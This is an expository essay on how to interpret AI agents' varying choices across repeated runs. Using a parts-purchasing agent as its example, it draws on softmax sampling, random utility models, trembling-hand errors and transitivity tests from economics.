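# Sampling randomness in AI agents: noise, hedging or indifference

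## What it means when an AI agent chooses differently each time

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that turns some of the model's text into actions, such as a search, a purchase or a change to a file, and gives the results back to the model as new input. An agent given the same task twice may act differently each time. People also choose different options from the same set on different occasions, and economists call this stochastic choice. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) cites experiments from as early as 1951 in which people gave different answers to the same choice between gambles. Economists still disagree about what such behaviour reveals about the chooser.

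Suppose a company has an agent that buys parts. Its prompt contains quotes from suppliers A and B for the same part and an instruction to order from one of them. The company runs the agent 100 times on this same prompt, giving it no record of the other runs. The agent orders from A 70 times and from B 30 times. What the company can infer from this about the agent's goals depends a lot on what caused the 30 orders from B.

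### From the prompt to the order

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, follow decisions of this kind from end to end. The program first packs everything the agent has to go on (instructions, quotes, the list of available tools) into one long sequence of tokens, the words and word-pieces that a language model works with. The model then computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens or hundreds of thousands. This step is arithmetic with fixed weights, and nothing random happens in it. A formula known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

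$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a sampling setting that divides the logits. A higher temperature spreads the choices more evenly across tokens.

The software then uses a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 to choose a token according to these probabilities. It adds that token to the sequence and repeats the computation for the next one. When the text is complete, the program parses it as an action, such as an order to supplier A, so a single different token can result in a different order.

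Hydari and Iqbal give an example of a customer-service agent with four possible next steps: look up the order (logit 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). With the same logits, the agent looks up the order 64% of the time at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. The sampling formula divides the logits by the temperature, so it doesn't work at zero. At that setting, software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time (greedy decoding).

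If the purchasing agent's order depends on one token, the supplier's name, and the temperature is 1, then a 70/30 split means the logit for A is higher than the logit for B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A hundred runs give only a rough estimate, since 70 orders for A would fit a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 78% reasonably well.

Many current agents write out some reasoning before they act, and each token of that reasoning is also sampled. A run that happens to begin with delivery times may end at B, and the earlier text may have nearly determined the choice by the time the supplier's name appears. The 70/30 split then describes how often the reasoning arrives at A, and does not correspond to a single gap of 0.85 in the model.

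Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but a little variation can remain. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that 1,000 requests with the same prompt about Richard Feynman at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round, different orders can give very slightly different sums. Fixing the order made all 1,000 answers identical.

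How much should this worry the company? *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that such numerical effects hardly touch probabilities close to 0 or 1 but do matter between 0.2 and 0.8, which is where a 70/30 choice lies. On the other hand, rounding overturns a greedy choice only when the two top scores are close, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, and a gap of 0.85 is not very close. Rounding is a poor candidate for the whole 30%, at least where one token decides. (A long stretch of reasoning offers many more near-ties.)

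The agent's environment can also vary between runs. If supplier B's website was down during some of them, the agent did not face the same choice all 100 times, and the company should exclude those runs before interpreting the results.

### Utility and revealed preference

A revealed preference is a preference inferred from what an agent chooses rather than what it says. Utility is a number assigned to each option so that better-ranked options have higher numbers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that a ranking must meet for such numbers to exist. The ranking must cover every pair of options, with ties allowed. It must also be transitive, meaning that an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C.

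Here "preference" means a pattern in behaviour. An agent can prefer supplier A in this sense whether or not it has experiences, and regardless of how it arrived at the choice. Wasson and colleagues test whether a model's moral choices fit any ranking, and they point out that a model could pass that test with an internal process that has no moral content.

It is easy to infer a preference from an agent that always orders from A, but if it orders from A only 70 times in 100, the inference requires some theory of the other 30 orders. One shortcut is to base that theory on how the model selects tokens. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) treat the logits as utilities and the single token that the model emits as its revealed preference. For closed models, whose logits they could not see, they sampled the same choice repeatedly, as the company does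 here. They show that softmax is mathematically identical to a standard economic model in which an agent adds random noise to fixed values and picks the option with the highest total.

The identity is exact, but it does not show that an agent values one option over another, because any pair of probabilities above zero has a corresponding gap in utility. A weighted coin that lands heads 70% of the time has a gap of 0.85, yet it does not value heads. Buchanan and Foster treat a stable preference as something to test for, by checking whether the gaps stay consistent from one menu to another.

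### Four readings of 70/30

Agranov and Ortoleva describe the main interpretations that economists have given to stochastic choice in people, and they carry over to the purchasing agent.

- A is worth somewhat more to the agent than B, and noise around those values does the rest (random utility).
- The agent prefers A, and each order to B is a slip (a tremble).
- The agent prefers a 70/30 mixture to ordering always from A or always from B, perhaps to avoid depending on one supplier (deliberate randomization, for which there is good evidence in people).
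- The agent has no preference between the two, and something else, such as which quote comes first in the prompt, sets the ratio.

Having no preference between the two suppliers can mean indifference or indecision. An indifferent agent ranks them as exactly equal, so any small improvement to one decides the choice. An undecided agent has no ranking between them, and a small improvement may not be enough to settle the matter. For example, a person who cannot choose between two careers often stays undecided after one employer raises its salary offer slightly, which would be odd if the careers had been exactly tied.

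Agranov and Ortoleva stress that predictions about new situations "vary greatly depending on the interpretation". Three changes to the purchasing agent's set-up show how the predictions differ.

| Reading | The order becomes much larger | B becomes slightly cheaper | Temperature goes to near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values plus noise | A's share rises | A's share falls a little | A every time |
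| Slip | Still 70/30 | Still 70/30, until B becomes the better buy and the ratio flips | A every time, if the slip happens in the draw |
| Deliberate mix | Still a mix, perhaps a more even one | The mix tilts a little towards B | A every time, unless the agent has another source of randomness |
| Indifference | Still 70/30 | B every time | Whichever supplier the irrelevant feature favours |
| Indecision | Still 70/30 | Possibly no change | Whichever supplier the irrelevant feature favours |

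Raising the stakes can distinguish noisy values from slips. Suppose the order doubles in size and the utility gap doubles with it, from 0.85 to 1.7. If the noise stays the same, A's share rises from 70% to 84%. Slips, or trembles, have by definition a fixed probability whatever the stakes, so they would leave the share at 70%. But if the noise doubles too, the share also stays at 70%, and the test can't distinguish noisy values from slips.

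The discount is better at picking out indifference. Under noisy values, a price cut that narrows the gap by 0.2 would take A from 70% to about 66%, a change too small to detect in 100 runs. Under indifference, the same cut should send every order to B, but only if the agent notices the price. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested AI shopping agents in a mock online shop where the listings were identical except that one was cheaper. With a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheaper listing in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o in more than 25%. Failures were much rarer with a 10% discount, and newer models made fewer of them, though GPT-4.1 still missed a slightly lower price about 9% of the time. An agent whose choices don't change after a tiny discount may be undecided, or it may have overlooked the discount.

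Turning the temperature down is probably the least informative of the three tests. When a single token decides the choice, A already has the higher logit, so greedy decoding picks A under nearly every reading. Even an agent that mixes deliberately will always pick A if its only way of mixing is to spread its probabilities 70/30, although its preferences have not changed. It can still mix if it can call a random-number tool and choose according to the result. If the agent is indifferent or undecided, and the order of the two quotes set the ratio, greedy decoding should pick B every time once the company swaps them. If the agent reasons before choosing, greedy decoding may not pick A even with the original order, because taking the most likely token at each step can lead to a conclusion that most sampled runs do not reach.

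Nobody outside the company that makes the model can run the temperature test on several recent models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from their requests whenever reasoning is on, and they cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 4.8 returns an error for any temperature other than the default, according to the May 2026 entries in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* updates. By August, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* listed the parameter's removal from the company's Python library.

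### Samples, wordings and situations

The four readings concern variation across repeated samples of the same prompt. An agent's choices can also vary with the wording of a question, for example when the company lists B's quote first or asks "which supplier is better?" instead of saying "place an order". They can vary with the situation too, such as when the part is urgent and B is closer.

Variation across situations may simply be good sense, but variation across wordings is harder to justify, and it is common. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for every pairing of seven moral principles, at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation. They read the probabilities directly from the model before any token was drawn, so none of the variation they found came from sampling. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order changed the model's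 ranking of the principles, or the way its choices failed to form a ranking. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm first in one order and second from last in the other. Wasson and colleagues were much less concerned about differences between levels of severity, since a model might reasonably weigh principles differently in graver cases.

Buchanan and Foster found a milder effect when they gave models choices between investments. Moving an option to a different place in the list could change how strongly a model favoured it, but the order of preference mostly stayed the same. The move changed which of two options the model preferred only when they were nearly tied.

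Pooling the three kinds of variation can be misleading. If the company had shuffled the quotes between runs, A had come first in 70 of them, and the agent always ordered from whoever was listed first, the tally would again be 70/30, with no randomness in the agent. Real studies face a similar problem. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, Claude Sonnet 4 bought one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. But the products' positions changed at random from trial to trial, and all three models were sensitive to position, so those shares combine the models' sampling randomness with the effect of position. Averaging can even create an apparent preference. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders and all six levels of severity, four of the five models appeared to have a neat moral ranking that matched none of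 the separate sets of choices behind the average.

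## Random utility: choices as values plus noise

On the random utility reading, the purchasing agent values supplier A somewhat more than supplier B, and chance disturbs the comparison on every run. The total that decides the choice is

$$U_i = u_i + e_i$$

where $u_i$ is the fixed utility of option $i$ and $e_i$ is a random error. The agent always takes the option with the highest total. It orders from B on the runs in which B's error exceeds A's by more than the gap between their utilities.

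### Where the model comes from

The idea started in psychology, as a way to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began with the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens many times gives different answers. He inferred that the perceived excellence of each specimen fluctuates around a most common value, and he called the standard deviation of that fluctuation the specimen's dispersion. The gap between two specimens is then

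$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two most common values and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the dispersions. The correlation $r$ allows for influences that affect both specimens at once, such as a judge's generous mood. The last term, $x_{12}$, converts the observed share of judgements into standard deviations of a normal curve. In the simplest case the dispersions are equal and the fluctuations independent. A 70/30 split gives $x_{12}$ = 0.52, so the gap is 0.74 times the dispersion.

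The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a similar model in a different way in 1959. As Rodríguez explains, Luce required that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. This property implies that each option has a positive weight $v_i$ and that the agent chooses it with probability $v_i / \sum_j v_j$. Writing each weight as $\exp(u_i)$ gives the softmax formula at a temperature of 1.

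Daniel McFadden brought the two strands together in economics. In his version, an option's utility is a value based on measurable features, such as price or travel time, plus an error that follows what is now usually called the Gumbel distribution. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) traces the work to Luce's theory and to a practical problem about selecting highway routes.

### Why Gumbel noise gives the softmax

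A standard Gumbel error $\varepsilon$ falls below a value $z$ with probability $F(z) = \exp(-\exp(-z))$. Its density, $f(z) = \exp(-z)\exp(-\exp(-z))$, has a single peak and a longer tail on the right. Suppose the temperature is 1, each option has an independent standard Gumbel error, and the error of option $i$ equals $z$.

Option $i$ has the highest total if every other option $j$ has an error below $z + u_i - u_j$. Because the errors are independent, the probability of this is a product:

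$$\prod_{j \neq i} F(z + u_i - u_j) = \exp\Big(-\exp(-z)\sum_{j \neq i}\exp(u_j - u_i)\Big)$$

The next step is to average over all the values that $z$ could take, weighting each by its density. The density contributes one more $\exp(-z)$ inside the outer exponential, which is the missing $j = i$ term of the sum. Writing $S = \sum_j \exp(u_j - u_i)$ for the completed sum gives

$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp(-z)\exp(-S\exp(-z))\,dz$$

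Substituting $t = \exp(-z)$ makes the integral easy:

$$P(i) = \int_0^{\infty} \exp(-St)\,dt = \frac{1}{S} = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j)}$$

For any other temperature, let the error be $e_i = T\varepsilon_i$. Dividing every total by $T$ does not change which one is highest, so the agent in effect compares $u_i/T + \varepsilon_i$. The same steps then give the softmax with each $u_i$ divided by $T$. Sampling a token at temperature $T$ is therefore exactly a random utility choice with Gumbel noise of scale $T$. Buchanan and Foster add the condition that the software must keep the whole vocabulary. This equivalence fails under sampling settings that first discard the least likely tokens.

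The software does not add thousands of Gumbel errors to the logits. But a program that did, and then picked the token with the highest total, would choose each token with the same probability as the software does, so nobody could tell from the choices which procedure produced them.

### What a gap of 0.85 measures

With only two suppliers, the formula reduces to

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(u_A - u_B)/T)}$$

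With $P(A)$ at 0.7 and $T$ at 1, the gap is again 0.85 logits, and B's error exceeds A's by more than that on 30% of runs. At a temperature of 2, the same split would need a gap of 1.69. We can infer only the ratio of the gap to the temperature from the company's 100 orders, not the level of either utility, since adding 10 to both logits would change no probability.

The gap also depends a little on the assumed noise. A standard Gumbel error has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the 0.85-logit gap for a 70/30 split is 0.66 standard deviations. Thurstone's model gives 0.74 for the same split.

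Economists often call the utility gap between two options the strength of preference. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from the economist Gerard Debreu, under which an agent chooses $a$ over $b$ more often than $c$ over $d$ exactly when $u(a) - u(b)$ is larger than $u(c) - u(d)$. If the noise is the same for every pair, errors become rarer as the gap grows. People's errors follow this pattern when they judge which line is longer or which light is brighter, tasks where the experimenter can measure the true difference.

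This lets the model predict choices it wasn't fitted to. Suppose the agent chooses supplier A over supplier B 70% of the time and, on another prompt, B over a third supplier C 70% of the time. The two gaps in value, each about 0.85, add up to about 1.69, so the agent should choose A over C about 84% of the time. A result of 70% would count against the model.

However, equal choice frequencies need not mean equally strong preferences. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, constructed a case with three handwriting specimens in which judges were more uncertain about some than others. The gap in quality was 50% larger in one pair than in another, but judgments of that pair were also noisier, so judges preferred the better specimen 71% of the time in both.

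### Errors around one utility, or a utility that changes

So far, the agent has had one set of values and has read them with errors. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, use the drift diffusion model to illustrate how this might happen in people. A person receives a stream of noisy signals about which of two options is better, adds them up, and chooses when the total crosses a threshold. On average the signals favour the better option, but less strongly when the options are close in value. The noise can therefore lead the person to choose differently on different occasions, even though they always rank the options the same way.

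"Random utility" can also mean that the values themselves change. In random expected utility, a model by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, the agent's whole utility function is drawn from a distribution on each occasion, and the agent maximizes it without error. Agranov and Ortoleva mention mood, information and framing as possible causes of the change. Strzalecki (2025), in *Risk*, also distinguishes random expected utility from models with additive shocks.

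It is quite natural to describe an agent that reasons before it acts as having a changing utility, because its early reasoning can settle whether it chooses by price or by delivery. The final choice then contains hardly any noise, but the criterion differs from run to run.

Formally, errors around one utility are a special case of a changing utility, since adding one run's errors to the fixed values produces a utility function for that run. In the wide sense, then, a random utility model is any probability distribution over rankings of the options. The narrow sense adds that the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The two differ in what they allow:

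| | One utility, independent Gumbel errors | Utility function changes between draws |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | Larger gaps make choices more consistent | Frequencies show how often A ranks first, not by how much |
| Regularity | Holds | Holds |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Holds | Can fail |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | Holds | Can fail |
| Options that are worse in every respect | The agent sometimes picks them | The agent never picks them, if every utility function ranks them lower |

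If the agent's criterion changes between runs, a 70/30 split may not show how strongly it prefers A to B. The agent could rank A far above B on 70 runs and far below it on 30. Doubling the size of the order might double every gap without changing any ranking, so A's share would stay at 70% and the stakes test would give the same result as it does for slips.

A model satisfies **regularity** if adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already there. Every random utility model has this property, assuming the new option does not change the distribution of utilities, because on any given draw, an existing option with the highest utility in the larger menu also has the highest in the smaller one. People sometimes violate regularity. *Mini-course on Stochastic Choice* (Strzalecki, 2018) lists a 1982 paper by Huber, Payne and Puto that reported violations after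 researchers added an option clearly inferior to one of the others. A language model might also violate it, since adding a third quote changes the prompt and can change all the logits.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that adding an option doesn't change the odds between the existing ones. Suppose the odds between suppliers A and B are 7 to 3, and B starts quoting under a second name, C, on identical terms. If those odds hold and C gets the same logit as B, the shares become 54% for A and 23% each for B and C, so A loses share only because B has two names. If the choices vary because the criterion changes between runs, A should instead keep the 70% of runs that favour it, and B and C should divide the other 30%. McFadden calls this independence a "sometimes undesirable property" of the logit model.

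**Options that are worse in every respect.** Suppose a person can choose €40 for certain, €39 for certain, or an even chance of €100 or nothing. Under random expected utility, the person may switch between the €40 and the gamble as their caution varies, but never takes the €39, because every utility function in the model ranks more money higher. If the person instead has one utility function and each option's value is subject to an independent error, they should take the €39 almost as often as the €40, because the two are worth almost the same.

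Offering a model a choice between an option and a strictly worse one is a clear test for errors, at least when the worse option is easy to recognise, but the result depends on the scoring. Buchanan and Foster count a model as respecting dominance if it is more likely to choose the better investment than one with a lower return and more risk. A model that chose the worse investment 40% of the time would still get a perfect score, so a perfect score cannot rule out errors.

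### Coherent draws that add up to a cycle

Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if an agent usually chooses A over B and B over C, it chooses A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. This holds whenever the errors are independent and share one distribution, because the agent then chooses the higher-utility option in a pair more often as the utility gap grows. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either.

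Now suppose the agent compares three suppliers and that each run settles on one of three criteria with equal probability.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A | B | C |
| Delivery time | B | C | A |
| Reliability | C | A | B |

The agent has a complete and transitive ranking on every run. It ranks A above B two-thirds of the time, when it goes by price or reliability, and B above C two-thirds of the time, when it goes by price or delivery time. Strong stochastic transitivity therefore requires it to choose A over C at least two-thirds of the time, but it does so only one-third of the time, when it goes by price. Across runs, its choices form a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in voting in 1785, with voters in place of runs.

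The pattern is compatible with random utility in the broad sense, since the agent maximizes some utility function on each run. It also satisfies regularity, because the agent picks A a third of the time when all three suppliers are available and at least as often when the company removes either of the others.

A mixture of rankings can produce only some cycles. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A", so the three frequencies can add up to at most 200%. Three frequencies of 70% would add up to 210%, so the company would have to conclude that the agent's ranking depends on which pair it sees, or that the sample was too small.

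Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, state that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true in the narrow sense they use, which is fixed scores plus independent noise with one common distribution. They found violations of strong stochastic transitivity in nearly all the language models and tasks they tested. They propose that each language model mixes several coherent orderings, perhaps because it learned from text by millions of authors and from annotators with different values. But a mixture of coherent orderings is still a random utility model in the wide sense. Their result is therefore evidence against one stable set of values plus that kind of noise, but it leaves open whether each draw maximizes some utility.

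### When some options are noisier than others

Choices can violate strong stochastic transitivity even with a single underlying ordering. Thurstone's paper on equally often noticed differences contains an example, although he did not describe it in these terms. Specimens B and C are equally good, and both are better than A. Judges largely agree about A and B but differ widely about C. They should prefer B to A about 90 or 95% of the time and split evenly between B and C, but prefer C to A only about 70 or 80% of the time.

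Normal noise can reproduce this. Let B and C have a utility of 1 and A a utility of 0, and let the errors have standard deviations of 0.5 for A and B and 1.2 for C. Then B is chosen over A 92% of the time, C over B 50%, and C over A 78%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 92% for the last pair. For the purchasing agent, C could be a supplier whose quote gives a vague delivery time, which the agent interprets differently from run to run.

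Unequal normal noise cannot produce a cycle, however. The difference between two normal errors is symmetric around zero, so the agent chooses the option with the higher utility more than half the time, however noisy either option is. Cycles can appear if the noise has a different, lopsided shape for each option. (Some sets of dice work like this: each die usually beats the next, and the last usually beats the first.)

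Chawla and colleagues' test assumes that noise is equal across options, so unequal noise could account for some of the violations they found. They also report one full cycle, in a model's choices about whom a runaway car should hit. A cycle is harder to explain with unequal noise, but 50 items contain 19,600 possible triples, so a few cycles would probably turn up by chance.

Allowing each option its own noise makes the model harder to test. Five specimens form ten pairs, which give ten choice frequencies to explain. If the noise is equal and independent, the only unknowns are the four gaps between the specimens' values, so many sets of frequencies would contradict the model. Thurstone counted nine unknowns when each specimen has its own dispersion and all pairs share an unknown correlation. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes an intermediate model for choices between pairs,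 in which some options are easier to tell apart than others. It relaxes strong transitivity but still restricts the frequencies. Some sets of frequencies fit both this model and random utility, but each also allows some that the other rules out.

### Are logits utilities?

If sampling from a softmax is a random utility choice, the logits might seem to be the agent's utilities. Buchanan and Foster see this as an advantage of studying language models, because economists have to estimate a person's utilities from choices, while a researcher can read an open model's logits directly.

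The derivation above does not support that conclusion, because it does not depend on where the $u_i$ come from. It would apply equally well to the weighted coin. McFadden warned in 1976 that researchers could use, or misuse, the logit model "without reference to choice theoretic foundations". Statisticians had also developed the multinomial logit for bioassay, which measures how organisms respond to doses of a substance, including responses that reveal no preference, such as an insect's death. Economists can also derive the softmax from an agent that likes to mix its choices, so the formula does not establish that the randomness is noise.

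A logit for a supplier's name could reflect the terms on offer, but it could also reflect how common the name is in ordinary text, or a habit of repeating whichever name came first. The company can separate some of these. Suppose A's quote comes first in the original prompt and the first-listed supplier leads by 0.85. The company swaps the quotes, and the first-listed supplier, now B, leads by 0.45. Buchanan and Foster's correction takes half the difference between the two gaps, which is 0.20, as the part that belongs to the suppliers. The other 0.65 belongs to the position. An agent with no position effect would then choose A only about 55% of the time. (The correction assumes that position adds the same amount in both prompts.)

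The best argument for treating logits as utilities would be consistency across many prompts. Within a single prompt, the logits always form a transitive ranking because they are numbers, but the softmax doesn't require logits from different prompts to agree. Twenty suppliers make 190 pairs, and the agent could in principle have an unrelated logit gap for each. If 19 gaps were enough to predict all 190, and the ranking stayed the same under new names, positions and wordings, a habit of wording would be a poor explanation. The evidence would be stronger still if the ranking changed when it should, for instance when supplier B cut its price below A's.

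Even then, the scores might represent a belief rather than a value. Thurstone's law also applies to judgements of which weight is heavier, and Chawla and colleagues fit the same kind of model to answers about which city has more people. An agent might order from A because it estimates that A's parts will last longer, and switch as soon as it learns otherwise. To tell whether the scores represent beliefs or values, the company would have to change the agent's beliefs about the parts without changing the offer.

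Buchanan and Foster's tests partly support the reply. The models mostly ranked investments consistently across menus, but adding an investment worse than both of the others often changed the odds between those two. The choices are therefore better evidence of which option a model prefers than of how strongly it prefers it. In the purchasing example, adding a third quote that no sensible buyer would accept could change the 0.85 considerably, even if A stayed ahead.

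## Trembling-hand error: slips that ignore the stakes

Under random utility with a fixed amount of noise, the purchasing agent orders from supplier B less often as A's value advantage over B grows. With a tremble, the agent prefers A but is as likely to order from B by mistake when A is far better as when A is barely better.

### Selten's trembling hand

The idea began in game theory as a way to rule out implausible equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Suppose two managers vote on a supplier, and the company buys from A only if both vote for A. Both prefer A, but if both vote for B, they are in equilibrium because neither can change the outcome alone.

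In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) eliminated equilibria of this kind by assuming that a player's hand may tremble, so that every available move has at least a small probability. Each manager must then allow for a slight chance that the other votes for A by mistake. A vote for A wins the order if that happens and makes no difference otherwise, so both should vote for A. An equilibrium is perfect in this sense if it is the limit of equilibria in games with trembles as the probability of a tremble shrinks to zero.

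Selten was mainly concerned with games that have several moves. An equilibrium of such a game can include foolish instructions for positions the players never reach, such as a threat that would hurt whoever carried it out. Trembles give every position some chance of arising, so the instructions have to make sense at every position. Selten also proved that every finite game of this kind has at least one perfect equilibrium, provided the players never forget what they knew or did earlier.

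These trembles are hypothetical, so nobody has to measure how often they happen. Their probability can also depend on the stakes. In 1978 Roger Myerson proposed a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which mistakes that hurt the player more are much less likely than those that hurt less. Economists introduced the fixed error rate when they used the idea of trembles to describe data.

### An error rate for data

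*The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* (Camerer and Harless, 1994) compares theories of how people choose between gambles, using 23 data sets. Researchers usually counted the answers that fitted a theory and ignored any pattern among the rest, but this paper's method uses both the count and the pattern. According to *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk* (Butler, Isoni and Loomes, 2012), the method assumes that people make mistakes at a rate that does not depend on any characteristic of the choice.

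For example, suppose a theory predicts that a person will choose A in each of three questions, and each answer has a 10% chance of being a slip. The pattern AAB then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%, and so do ABA and BAA. The pattern ABB has a probability of only 0.9%. If 8% of people answer ABB, slips are a poor explanation and the theory is probably missing something.

Moffatt and Peters (2001), in *Testing for the presence of a tremble in economic experiments*, define a tremble as a decision made completely at random. If an agent trembles with probability $e$ and has $n$ options, then

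$$P(\text{best}) = 1 - e + \frac{e}{n}, \qquad P(\text{any other}) = \frac{e}{n}$$

The first formula includes $e/n$ because a random pick sometimes lands on the best option. With two suppliers, only half of the trembles lead to a wrong order. The company's 30 orders for B therefore imply $e$ = 0.6, so the agent ignored the quotes on 60 of its 100 runs and ordered from A by luck on half of those. A rate that high is hard to call a slip. If the agent had ordered from B only twice, $e$ would be 0.04, which is much more believable for an agent that otherwise works properly.

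An agent may also have both noisy values and an occasional tremble. The probability of choosing A is then $(1-e)F + e/2$, where $F$ is the probability under noise alone. Moffatt and Peters use three standard statistical tests to check whether data contain a tremble at all, which in this formula means checking whether $e$ is above zero. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, compared trembles with changing preferences and with noise around fixed values, and tried various combinations, using data from two samples of 46 people. (Mixture models of language models' choices can include the same random-pick term.)

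### Telling a tremble from noise

Suppose the company makes B's offer steadily worse and leaves A's alone. The table shows the share of orders that go to B. The columns that include noise use a temperature of 1.

| Utility gap | Noise only | Tremble only, e = 0.6 | Noise and a tremble, e = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 30% | 30% | 31% |
| 1.7 | 16% | 30% | 17% |
| 3.4 | 3.3% | 30% | 5.1% |
| 6.8 | 0.1% | 30% | 2.1% |

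In the last column, noise accounts for nearly all the orders for B when the gap is small, and the tremble accounts for nearly all of them when the gap is large. The company should therefore look for trembles in choices that ought to be easy. It will need many runs, because if the agent orders wrongly 2% of the time, 100 runs have a 13% chance of containing no wrong order, and it takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

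A dominated option, one that is worse than another in every respect, gives a sharper test. Suppose the company adds a quote from supplier D with a higher price, a later delivery date and a shorter guarantee than A's. A changing criterion never leads the agent to pick D, and independent errors lead it to pick D less often as D's terms get worse. An agent that trembles picks D as often as B, however bad D's terms are, because a slip is equally likely to land on any supplier. A single order for D could come from noise or a tremble, but the company can tell them apart by trying several versions of D, priced at perhaps 2%, 20% and 200% more than A.

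Trembling is formally equivalent to ranking the options completely at random on a fraction $e$ of runs. The constant-error model is therefore a random utility model in the wide sense, and it satisfies regularity. But half of those random rankings place D above A, which no sensible buyer would do.

The two readings also differ when the company compares suppliers in pairs. If the agent chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, independent Gumbel errors imply that it chooses A over C 84% of the time. A constant tremble rate implies only 70%, because the larger difference in value between A and C doesn't make a slip less likely.

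People choose less consistently when options are close in value, which a fixed error rate alone can't explain. Agranov and Ortoleva found that people who faced the same gambles repeatedly almost never varied their answers when one option was clearly better, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found more inconsistency between options that were closer in utility. Butler and colleagues call a fixed error rate "inadequate in most circumstances". They also criticise the model many economists treat as standard, which gives each option's value its own independent error, because it predicts many more dominated choices than people usually make. One natural compromise is to combine a utility function that changes between choices, which rules out dominated choices, with a small tremble to explain the few that people do make.

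The AI shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested did not have a constant error rate either, since they missed small discounts more often than large ones. A tremble might still explain some of the mistakes that remained at the 10% discount.

### Is "slip" only a label?

A sceptic could object that "slip" is just a name for whatever the rest of the model fails to explain. The objection is fair for the company's 100 orders, because any share for B up to 50% fits some value of $e$. The results of a single prompt therefore cannot count against the tremble reading.

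The objection is much weaker once the company has results from several prompts, because a single value of $e$ then has to fit all of them. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, argues that models of randomness in choice are substantive hypotheses that researchers can often test in their own right. The constant-error model predicts a flat error rate and some choices of dominated options, and experimenters can test both predictions. Evidence from people counts against the flat rate, so the model can be refuted and is not just a label. However, the objection holds if the company lets $e$ take a new value for every prompt, because the model can then fit almost anything.

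The error model a researcher chooses can also change what they conclude about preferences. Butler and colleagues point out that many choices long regarded as systematic violations of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, are compatible with it under some assumptions about noise.

### Faults that would look like trembles

Mixing up labels is one error an AI agent could make at a rate that doesn't depend on the stakes. Suppose an order form lists supplier B as option 1 and supplier A as option 2, and the agent reasons its way to A but then writes "1". The logit gap at that token reflects how reliably the model copies its conclusion into the form, which may have little to do with how much better A's terms are. Sampling from a softmax is mathematically equivalent to utility noise, but it can still produce a flat error rate if the draw that goes wrong comes after the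 agent has compared the suppliers. Greedy decoding would remove this kind of slip as long as the correct label has the highest logit.

Formatting failures could have a similar effect. If the agent answers in an ordinary sentence when the program expects a structured form, the program may fail to read the answer and fall back on a default supplier. These errors don't depend on the stakes, but they all go to the default, whereas the constant-error model spreads errors evenly across the options. They inflate B's share if B is the default, and may go unnoticed if A is. The company can find them by changing the default or comparing the agent's raw text with the orders the program placed.

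Some mistakes that people would also call slips do not fit the model. If the agent makes a small arithmetic error when adding up delivery charges, the error changes its choice only when the totals are close, so the results look like utility noise. An agent that double-checks expensive orders will make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Long or badly laid-out quotes may raise the error rate whatever the prices, so the company should keep the layout the same while it varies the gap.

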